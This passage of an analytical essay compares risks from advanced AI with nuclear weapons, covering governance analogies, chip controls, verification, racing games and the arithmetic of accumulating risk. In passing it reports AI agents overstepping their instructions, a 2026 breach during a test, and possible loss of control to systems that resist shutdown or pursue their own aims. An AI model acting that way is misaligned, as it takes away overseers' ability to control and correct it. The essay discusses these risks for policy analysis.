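AI may also seem especially dangerous just because it is new. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones. Many people think flying is more dangerous than driving, though it is not. AI is unfamiliar, and people feel they have no control over it, so he expects it to alarm them however dangerous it actually is. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, says in the same article that he worries far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI doing so.

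This is a good reason to distrust public anxiety as a measure of risk, but a weaker objection to the specialists who raise the alarm, many of whom have worked on AI for decades. Zack Korman, founder of an AI security company, criticizes them on different grounds. He was at Oxford when many of these fears took shape there, and thinks too many people now interpret every event through a story they adopted over a decade ago. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a similar accusation from the other side, suggesting that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

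Neither explanation settles who is right. Hammitt's observation also implies that people underrate old dangers, and nuclear war is a likely example. If people overrate new risks and underrate familiar ones, a comparison of AI with older risks should correct for both errors, not just discount the risk from AI.

### Old and new pathways

Misuse of AI is a variant of an old risk. It requires none of the four premises, because a person supplies the goal and the plan. AI may give many more people dangerous abilities, but governments have long tried to keep weapons from people who would misuse them.

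Accidents are also familiar. Perrow's account of complex, tightly coupled systems applies to networks of AI agents about as well as to reactors, and the misconfigured evaluations of 2026 are consistent with it. Structural risks have precedents in railway timetables and arms races, although AI could create pressures faster than governments can negotiate.

Gradual harm is harder to classify. Job losses, propaganda and surveillance all predate AI, and so does the idea of a society that weakens until it breaks. Chin models a version that goes further, in which AI systems displace people from paid work across the economy, and most people lose the income they need to live and eventually their say over their own lives. Earlier automation displaced workers from particular trades but still needed human labour somewhere. If AI removed that need altogether, workers might lose the bargaining power that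 let them win reforms during industrialisation. This danger would be new, but it depends on AI replacing nearly all human labour.

Loss of control to a capable planning system is the only pathway without a close precedent. Hostile states are the closest comparison, but they cannot multiply at will, and their leaders depend on other people to carry out orders. The evidence that AI systems will acquire all four properties is incomplete. Agents have now overstepped their instructions in the real world, but sustained resistance to shutdown and unaided self-improvement remain predictions. A government could reasonably treat loss of control as a new class of risk before it is certain that any such system exists, just as biologists have warned about mirror bacteria though none have been created.

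## How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds for AI

Officials and AI developers looking for a precedent for AI usually choose the atomic bomb, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a commission advising the US Congress called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. A few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Sam Altman of OpenAI and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, have instead proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Whether the comparison supports either side depends on which features AI shares with the bomb.

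### Eight features

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | What follows for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it destroys | Blast, heat, radiation and possibly nuclear winter | Through other things, such as malware, pathogens or the people it persuades | Counting weapons is not enough; defenders also have to protect the targets |
| Dual use | Reactors can run without bomb-grade material | One model can serve both chemists and poisoners | A treaty cannot simply allow civilian AI and ban the rest |
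| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Export controls can slow both |
| Detectability | Radioactive traces | Large data centres are visible, but their computations are not | Inspectors need access to the machines |
| Who builds it | States | Mostly private companies | Governments have to regulate at home first |
| Cost of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A copy costs almost nothing | Controls have to work before a release or theft |
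| When the danger arises | Mainly in use | In development, on release and in use | Deterring use covers only part of the danger |
| Verification by rivals | Decades of practice, with gaps | Largely untried | Agreements should limit things that inspectors can measure |

Nuclear weapons and AI are most alike in their dependence on scarce inputs. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that few states can enrich uranium on an industrial scale and few organisations have enough chips to build a leading AI model. By their count, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But a limit on chips, unlike a limit on uranium, would weaken over time. Physics sets the minimum amount of fissile material a bomb needs, whereas *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given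 result threefold a year. If that continues, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered equipment that ordinary companies and universities own.

Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, explain that plutonium and enriched uranium leave such distinctive signatures that inspectors can expose secret work from tiny traces. Chips leave no such signature. Satellites can find a large data centre from its buildings and power lines, but it looks the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or running an online shop.

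Even with nuclear weapons, what rivals could agree on has depended on what they could verify. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens its warnings about AI with the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when the United States and the Soviet Union were divided over the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and underground testing continued. Negotiators on AI would probably make a similar bargain, perhaps limiting very large clusters of chips but not what a small laboratory does with a model it already has.

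AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how easily it can be copied. Soviet spies stole designs from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, and it did not test a bomb until 1949. Someone who steals the weights of an AI model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. The thief can then cheaply remove the developer's safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen data. Klyman and Piliero add that many models just one generation behind the best are free to download.

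They also think the line between civilian and military use is much firmer for nuclear technology than for AI. A country can run its reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has arrangements on that basis with nearly 50 countries. But the line is blurrier than this suggests, because centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb fuel. That is why Iran's enrichment plants caused a long international crisis. Still, inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous a general-purpose AI model is. Regulators can test a model for particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a nerve agent, and restrict access if it has them.

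Private companies built 51 of the notable machine-learning models of 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which answered to a president, today's AI developers answer mainly to investors and customers. A treaty between governments will therefore achieve little unless each government can control its own companies. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an episode of a podcast on nuclear strategy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that establishing that control is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

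The last difference between nuclear weapons and AI is when the danger starts. A warhead in storage is dangerous mainly because someone might fire it, so deterrence covers most of the danger. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a test, and a threat of retaliation could not have prevented it because nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack. Deterrence might still stop a government from using AI against another country, but protection against loss of control has to begin while developers are training and testing a system.

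### What scholars have taken from the nuclear record

Despite these many differences, researchers still compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works to find out what scholars use the comparison for. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. The review covers works that are mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly draw on the nuclear domain, which Hatz defined broadly enough to include Cold War strategy. It excludes works that mention the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that make no recommendations about AI, and studies that only propose extending existing law to cover AI in weapons.

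The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

- Early development. These authors study the years when the bomb was only a theory and the years just after 1945. Toby Ord concludes from the Soviet spying that AI developers should not put off safety research until the last moment, since secrecy would not keep rivals far behind. Others note that governments briefly took radical ideas such as the Baruch Plan seriously, though the plan failed.
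- International security. Some works adapt deterrence to AI. Others would restrict chips as governments restrict fissile material. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would share the benefits of AI among states that regulate it and keep key inputs from those that stay outside.
- International institutions. The IAEA is the favourite model, but most who examine it advise against copying it directly. They point to its own trouble with enforcement and to the difficulty of monitoring software.
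- Domestic safety. This group looks at nuclear power, along with aviation and medicines. One proposal borrows from reactor regulation the rule that a developer must show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed threshold.

The writers cited here disagree most about verification. Mauricio Baker, who studied the successes and failures of nuclear inspection, thinks AI could become about as verifiable as nuclear arms if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods early. Others doubt it, because AI software is opaque, changes quickly and has many makers. Governments would still have to build the inspection system Baker describes.

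Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two domains differ. Concepts such as deterrence and stability help analysts describe precisely how an AI rivalry departs from the Cold War. The comparison also offers cautionary lessons, which often depend on the differences. If inspections worked for uranium because it is radioactive, the lesson for AI is to find something else to inspect. Finally, the comparison widens the range of policies people will consider. Someone proposing international control of advanced chips can point out that statesmen once discussed handing the atomic bomb over to an international body.

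This is a good reply to critics who think a list of differences is enough to reject the comparison. But the review sampled works written to draw lessons from the nuclear domain, so it is unsurprising that they contain some. The review shows how scholars reason and does not test whether governments that follow them choose better policies. The wider imagination can also work against control, because the Manhattan Project makes a state-funded race look as thinkable as international control.

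### The critics

Afina and Lewis object first to the level of alarm. They wrote in 2023 that nuclear weapons posed a known, quantifiable existential risk from early on, while there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic one. "Quantifiable" is too strong, because the probability of nuclear war is so uncertain. The breaches of 2026 have since supplied some evidence of the risk from AI, though none came close to a catastrophe. Afina and Lewis's worry that governments could do harm by acting too fast therefore still has some force, though less than it had in 2023.

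Some people would rather borrow from fields other than nuclear weapons. A regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration could require developers to release a product in stages, with audits and risk assessments along the way, and an international panel like the one on climate change could collect the evidence. Staged release suits a product whose faults appear in use, but it would not catch a system that does its damage during a test unless the regulator's authority began before the first test.

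Klyman and Piliero recommend rules on conduct, since the technology itself will spread. They cite the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted how warships manoeuvred near each other without limiting the fleets themselves. A similar agreement on AI could require states to tell each other about dangerous incidents or the start of a large training run. They also admire a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through hacking. This precedent is less encouraging, because by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. Rules on conduct are worth having, but they work best when each side can see what the other is doing, as navies can at sea.

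In *Today's AI Threat*, Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack (2024) object to comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. They think nuclear winter is a closer comparison, because AI disrupts global systems through uncertain, complicated chains of effects. Their examples are disinformation, polarisation and fake media that undermine democratic debate. They also warn that an all-or-nothing picture of AI could revive the thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

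The comparison with nuclear winter suits the accumulative harms that Kasirzadeh describes. Nuclear winter would hurt the attacker too, so even a country that defeated its enemy could end up losing. Similarly, a country that won the AI race could find its own institutions damaged by what it had built. But nuclear winter would follow from a nuclear war, which governments could choose never to fight, while the harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack list have no such single trigger. The comparison also helps little with a sudden loss of control, which might leave no time for a slow cascade.

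*Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, Minval Politika's Russian translation of a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article that Gibbons quotes, argues that admirers of the nuclear record credit treaties with results that owed much to pressure, cost and luck. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes after the United States offered protection and threatened to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up because of the expense. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to get the bomb anyway. The article also argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and that the recent breaches are too remote from most people's lives to create lasting political pressure for oversight.

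If they are right, the comparison with nuclear weapons makes every proposal for an "IAEA for AI" look more promising than it is. Such an agency could still be useful. Afina and Lewis, who also reject the nuclear model for AI, call the IAEA's inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and credit the agency with helping to reverse several violations. Both accounts can be true if inspectors mostly find the cheating and powerful states then apply the pressure to end it, but nobody yet does either job for AI.

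Gibbons thinks the debate has neglected three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project as a frame. She finds the analogy helpful for command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a leading AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that others might later use to harm millions. The missiles do their damage within the hour, while the harm from a model comes later and through its users. A company may also be able to partly reverse a release by cutting off customers who use its own servers, though it can never recall published weights. Some nuclear states require more than one person to approve a launch, and a similar rule for releasing powerful models would be easy to write.

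AI developers could learn more from nuclear safety than they have so far. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) recounts how American nuclear researchers devised the first formal methods of risk analysis early in the Cold War, and warns of a race to the bottom in how the United States sets risk thresholds for AI in defence. These methods are hard to apply to AI. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of thousands of valves, but no such record exists for a new model's behaviour, so any threshold for it would rest largely on judgement.

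The Manhattan Project frame is the most misleading of the three, because it implies that a clear rival is close behind and that the first to finish will be safe. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, recalls that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to build the bomb before Germany did. But Germany had dropped the idea of an all-out bomb programme by 1942. Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly everyone else stayed. The bomb did not bring lasting safety either, since the arms race that followed exposed the United States to destruction for the first time. The slogan is also vague. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes a government programme in which rival companies would disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety rules to head off an arms race, which is close to the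 opposite of what the congressional commission wanted.

### Which game are AI developers playing?

Cold War strategists used simple games to explain why two rivals might endanger themselves, and the columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, applies several of them to AI. He begins with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who in 1953 likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Writers often paired the scorpions with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to betray the other. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, but each may settle for a rabbit if he doubts the other will turn up.

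Suppose two developers must each choose to race or to pace themselves, which means slowing down until their safeguards catch up. Without any danger, each developer gets 3 points if both pace themselves, 4 if only it races, 1 if only its rival races, and 2 if both race. In a catastrophe, each loses 100 points. The table shows the points left after subtracting the expected loss at different levels of danger. The numbers are invented.

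| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if one races | 0 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Chance of catastrophe if both race | 0 | 3% | 3.5% |
| Your payoff if both pace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Your payoff if only you race | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Your payoff if only your rival races | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Your payoff if both race | 2 | −1 | −1.5 |

In the first column, racing earns more points whatever the rival does, so both sides race and get 2 points each instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. They can avoid this if the game repeats, which Kluth thinks is how the Cold War became stable. If each side answers any cheating by racing from then on, a side that cheats gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later round. Cheating then brings no net gain as long as there is at least an even chance of another round. Both conditions are harder to meet in an AI race,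 because a developer may not notice that its rival has cheated, and a large enough lead could end the game before any punishment arrives.

In the second column, the best reply is to do the opposite of the rival. Kluth thinks Chicken may be the better comparison for AI, since its players can lose control of events. He describes two enemies standing in a room full of petrol, each holding matches, an image he credits to the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling. The image captures the risk of an accident, but a driver who swerves in Chicken survives, while an AI developer who stops is still exposed to whatever its rival builds. Chicken is a better model of a crisis between governments, for instance if each threatened to attack the other's data centres.

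The third column fits best if loss of control is a serious danger and one reckless developer is enough to cause it. Your best move is then to match your rival, pacing if it paces and racing if it races. With these payoffs, pacing is worthwhile against a rival that paces if a lone racer brings more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. It is worthwhile against a rival that races only if your restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If both conditions hold, pacing is the better choice whatever your rival does.

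Developers and governments disagree about those probabilities, so they may not all be playing the same game. Kluth quotes Donald Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins", which is how the race looks to someone who puts the danger near zero. Amodei has urged the industry to pace itself, a position closer to the Stag Hunt. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change the game without any treaty. But even in a Stag Hunt, each side needs assurance that the other will cooperate, and developers could get it only through some form of inspection.

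The games also leave out much of what drives real races. Hatz describes a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a patent race. It suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. All of these games assume that only people are playing, which would stop being true if an AI system began to pursue its own aims.

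### Inferences that survive and inferences that fail

These inferences from nuclear weapons survive:

- Restricting a scarce input can buy time. Chips can play part of the role of fissile material, provided that regulators keep updating the limits.
- Rivals can share safety technology. The United States shared permissive action links, which lock a weapon until someone enters a code, with the Soviet Union. Jeffrey Ding's history of such cooperation, which Hatz summarises, suggests that more complex safety technology takes much more trust, because sharing it may reveal secrets.
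- One person should not hold the power to expose millions to grave danger.
- Nuclear power is a useful model for regulating companies. Its rules on reporting incidents and on who pays for an accident address private operators, which arms control does not.

These fail:

- "An agency like the IAEA could police AI as it polices uranium." The inspectors would first need something as measurable as uranium to inspect.
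- "The threat of retaliation will keep the peace." It cannot deter an accident or a system that nobody controls.
- "Whoever builds it first will be safe." That assumes the builder can control what it has built, and even the bomb gave the United States only four years without a nuclear rival.
- "A disaster will force governments to act, as Hiroshima did." That fails if the first disaster is an existential one.

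## Risks run once and risks that accumulate

Nuclear weapons have put the world at risk in two ways. On 16 July 1945, American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test, although some of them had once feared that such a blast might set fire to the atmosphere. That danger was over within seconds, but the danger that governments will use nuclear weapons in a war has lasted ever since, and each year adds to the total risk.

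In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks, which come from remaining in some condition, from step risks, which come from passing into a new one. Ord adopted the distinction in *The Precipice* but calls step risks transition risks. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids to explain why the distinction matters. If nobody can deflect asteroids, the chance that one of a given size will have hit the Earth is higher by 2030 than by 2029, so there is always some reason to reduce a state risk sooner. The danger of a transition does not generally depend on how long it takes, and whether to hurry or delay it depends on what people would do with the extra time.

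Natural risks are mostly state risks, while many human-made ones arise in transitions. Ord thinks human-made risks are far larger than natural ones. According to the EA Forum entry, this implies that most existential risk lies in transitions. That may be true for this century, but a standing nuclear arsenal is a human-made state risk, and state risks accumulate. After about 105 years, a state risk of 0.1% a year adds up to more than a single transition risk of 10%.

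### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might heat more nitrogen and spread the reaction around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the laboratory that built the bomb, travelled to Michigan to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two wanted further experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe, who later led the bomb project's theorists, did his own calculation. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

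Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in detail in a secret report in 1946, the year after the test. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Hot electrons lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three men called the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain the "safety factor". It shrank as the air got hotter but stayed above 1, with a low of 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

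A margin of 1.6 seems small when everyone's life depends on it, but it came from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The 1946 report assumed that nitrogen would react much more readily than expected, and that every reaction would release the largest possible amount of energy. No bomb planned at the time could have come near the dangerous temperature either. Wiescher and Langanke say that a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees, which is tens of thousands of times too cool. Even so, the report ended by calling for more work, because its argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

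The best-known figure for the odds that the test would ignite the air comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959. She reported that he had approved the test after calculating a chance slightly below one in three million. Bethe later replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all. The figure could only have described how confident the physicists were, since the air either would have burned or would not, and weapons calculations can be wrong, as the Castle Bravo test later showed. The enormous gap in temperature is a better reason for confidence than the odds.

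The Trinity test showed that a 20-kiloton explosion would not ignite the air. It did not show that the decision to go ahead was sound, since nobody would have survived to record the opposite result, and it did not answer the question for larger bombs. Wiescher and Langanke explain that the worry persisted as scientists planned underwater tests and hydrogen bombs up to a thousand times as powerful. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions, without directly telling the experimenters what the data were for. They found that nitrogen fused even less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. The question was settled by the time the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb in 1961. The risk had been taken in a series of steps rather than all at once, and the best measurements came after the first step.

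In September 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* held up the physicists as a model for the AI debate. It called for similar rigour in assessing a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The demand is fair, but the precedent also places a burden of proof on developers. Teller's colleagues did not require him to prove that the air would burn but tried to prove that it would not, and they overstated the danger wherever they were unsure. AI developers have no comparable calculation for a superintelligence, so by the physicists' standard they are not ready to build one.

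Delaying the Trinity test until the accelerator measurements were done would not have made it any more likely to ignite the atmosphere. The reason to hurry was the war, and Germany had surrendered by July 1945.

### The arithmetic of a standing arsenal

An arsenal that stays ready for use exposes people to danger year after year. Call the hazard rate r, the chance of catastrophe in each period, and suppose that it never changes. The chance of getting through n periods is then

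(1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

and the average wait before the catastrophe is about 1/r periods. Estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war differ enormously, so take 1% as a round number. The chance of avoiding war is 90% over ten years, 50% over 69 years and 37% over a century. The average wait is about 100 years. If people could recover from the war, this would be the average gap between one nuclear war and the next. If they could not, it would be the expected length of humanity's future.

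The absence of nuclear war so far is strong evidence against an annual risk as high as 5%, but it does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, and no state has used one in war in those 77 years. The chance of this would have been about 2% if the risk had been 5% a year throughout, 46% at 1%, and 93% at 0.1%. The record therefore favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. Yet over the next century, an annual risk of 1% gives a 63% chance of nuclear war, and 0.1% gives about 10%.

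Over much longer periods, even a small constant risk makes catastrophe nearly certain. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, on his blog Reflective Altruism. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep its risk below about 7 in 100 million per century. At 10% per century, its chance of surviving ten centuries is 35%.

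Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives assumes a steady population of a billion people, each living a hundred years, for a billion years. With a constant extinction risk of 10% a century, humanity could expect to last only nine more centuries. That would mean about nine billion future lives, roughly a millionth of his estimate.

### Why the hazard has to keep falling

The outlook is much better if the danger shrinks. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and halves every century after that. The chance of surviving for ever is

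0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81%

If the hazard is 10% in the first century and halves every century after that, the hazards add up to 10% + 5% + 2.5% + …, which never exceeds 20%. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens therefore cannot exceed 20% either. In general, the chance of surviving for ever stays above zero only if the hazard rates add up to a finite number. If the hazard is instead 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on, with the first century's rate divided by the number of the century, it falls every century but the sum grows without limit, so the chance of survival slowly drops towards zero.

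| Risk per century | Survive 10 centuries | Survive 100 centuries | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 10% divided by the number of the century | 74% | 59% | 0 |
| 10%, halving every century | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Constant 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 0 |

Living with a threat therefore works in the long run only if its hazard keeps falling. But a society that held its risk at 0.01% a century would have an even chance of lasting almost 7,000 centuries, which is further ahead than any government plans. By contrast, a nuclear standoff with a 1% chance of war each year might be a defensible policy for a decade or two while people look for something better, but as a permanent arrangement it would almost certainly end in war.

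Elimination has to meet the same condition. If a ban left a constant chance of breakout and war, the risk would also accumulate, though more slowly.

It is hard to say whether the nuclear hazard is falling fast enough. Warhead numbers have fallen steeply since the Cold War, which probably limits the damage a war could do but is weak evidence of how likely a war is. The existential hazard is the chance of war multiplied by the chance that the war ends humanity's prospects, so smaller arsenals can reduce it even if war becomes no less likely.

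### Thorstad's challenge and existential security

Ord calls the goal existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. *State space of x-risk trajectories* describes a similar condition, "existential safety", in which society has enough wisdom and coordination to guarantee its future, perhaps with help from AI. Both ideas depend on the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity is passing through a few unusually dangerous centuries, and if it survives them, the danger will fall to a very low level.

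Thorstad challenges the hypothesis in *High risk, low reward*. He first shows how much depends on it, using a simple model that he takes from Ord. Let v be the value of a century of human life, and r the constant risk of extinction in each century. Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which counts this century and the expected centuries after it. Multiply the two, and r cancels out:

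f × r × v/r = f × v

In this model, cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%. A higher risk means there is more to prevent, but also a shorter future to protect. The highest risk estimates therefore don't make the strongest case for protecting the far future, though people often assume they do.

Thorstad then looks for assumptions that would restore the usual conclusion. Suppose each century is worth more than the last, for example because populations grow. If the value rises by the same amount each century and the risk is 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only half a century. Even a policy that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century. The value rises greatly only if the time of perils is short and followed by near safety. The table gives the value, in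 centuries of human life, of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and a long life ahead if they survive, should spend heavily on getting through it. If the same daily risk lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

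Thorstad sees little reason to expect a short period of danger. Pessimists think the present is dangerous because people have invented powerful technologies, and future technologies will be more powerful still. Ord answers that humanity may mature, gaining virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this answer lacks detail. He reasons that a country with a twentieth of the world's people already bears a twentieth of the loss from extinction, so uniting the world would raise that country's stake in survival at most twentyfold, far less than pessimists need. But this counts only unity's effect on the motive to spend on safety. Unity would also remove the main cause of nuclear war, which is rivalry between nuclear powers.

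He takes more seriously an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who divides the economy into one sector that produces consumer goods and another that produces safety. In his model the hazard at time t is

δ<sub>t</sub> = δ × C<sub>t</sub><sup>ε</sup> × H<sub>t</sub><sup>−β</sup>

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety, and δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are equal, the hazard depends only on the ratio of consumption to safety. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so a society that spends its resources well moves workers and research into safety. Under a range of assumptions the hazard rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero, which would give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

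Thorstad replies that most of the danger comes from technology, not consumption, and that safety research can create dangers of its own. A system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. Governments have reason to underspend on safety, because each bears the full cost of its spending while the whole world shares the benefit. A comment under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's forum post on the same subject, suggests that the model depends mainly on how fast safety research reduces risk. If each round of research removes a fixed share of the danger and the rounds come quickly enough, the sum of the hazard over time can be finite. Nobody has shown that this holds for nuclear weapons or AI.

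One reply to Thorstad is that his argument concerns only whether reducing extinction risk is *astronomically* valuable. Cutting a 20% extinction risk by a tenth lowers it by two percentage points, which saves an expected 160 million of the eight billion people now alive, without counting anyone in the future.

Another reply is that nobody knows the hazard rate, and that this uncertainty makes the expected future longer than the average rate implies. Suppose there is an even chance that the true risk is 10% a century and an even chance that it is 0.001%. The chance of surviving a hundred centuries is the average of the survival chances under each rate, which is about 50%, nearly all of it from the safer possibility. Averaging the rates first, to about 5%, would wrongly give a 0.6% chance. A modest probability that Ord is right can therefore give the future great expected value. Thorstad can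 answer that this probability needs evidence like any other, and that the prospect of enormous value makes it tempting to accept a number with little evidence.

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agrees with Thorstad that removing risks one at a time will not be enough, and looks to space settlement as a solution. Widely separated settlements would help if their risks were independent. If each of five settlements had a 10% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all five in the same century would be 1 in 100,000. Adding settlements would lower it further, and survivors could rebuild the ones that failed. But a hostile superintelligence could pursue people from one settlement to another, so distance would offer the least protection against the dangers that most worry Ord.

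Ord can also reply that existential security is a goal, not a forecast. Thorstad's own formulas support aiming for it. In his model, cutting the risk by 90% in every century is worth 45 centuries of human life, while the same cut in this century alone is worth nine-tenths of a century. He doubts that any institution could keep risk down for millions of years, and experience supports him. Even so, the gap between these two values is a strong reason to prefer lasting measures, such as dismantling a weapon and the means of making it, to measures that each new government has to renew.

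### AI as a way out of nuclear risk

If a standing arsenal cannot be safe forever, something has to end the danger. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that AI might do it, for example by bringing civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk. Thorstad mentions the idea but sets it aside as too large to settle in one paper. Some enthusiasts argue that nuclear war will come sooner or later if nothing changes, so humanity should build superintelligence as fast as it can. That would exchange the state risk of nuclear war for the transition risk of creating superintelligence.

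*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* frames the choice as one of timing, because each year of waiting adds state risk. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and that one such war in twenty would end humanity's prospects, which makes the existential hazard 0.05% a year. Suppose also that a superintelligence built today would carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe but would end the nuclear danger if all went well.

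Waiting ten years would add about 0.5% of nuclear risk. The wait would be worthwhile if ten years of safety research brought the transition risk below about 9.5%, which is only a small reduction. If research removed a twentieth of the remaining transition risk every year, waiting would be worthwhile for about 45 years, until that risk was down to roughly 1%. If the existential nuclear risk were ten times as high, at 0.5% a year, even the first year's research would barely offset the added danger, so there would be almost no reason to wait.

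The case for hurrying thus requires both a high chance of nuclear war and a high chance that humanity would not recover from it. Someone who treats every nuclear war as equal to extinction, ignoring the chance of recovery, would put the risk from ten years' delay at nearly 10% and would hurry.

Another argument for speed is that, if the danger depends only on how advanced technology is, passing quickly through the dangerous levels would shorten exposure to them. The argument might hold for a hazard like a nuclear standoff, which lasts until better technology ends it. It does not hold for a risk that depends on how well developers understand a system when they first run it, because haste reduces their understanding.

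The exchange also depends on the nuclear danger staying constant during the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that destabilising advances in AI could raise the odds of war between great powers. If a ten-year race meant to escape nuclear risk doubled the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 2%, the chance of nuclear war during that decade would rise from about 10% to 18%.

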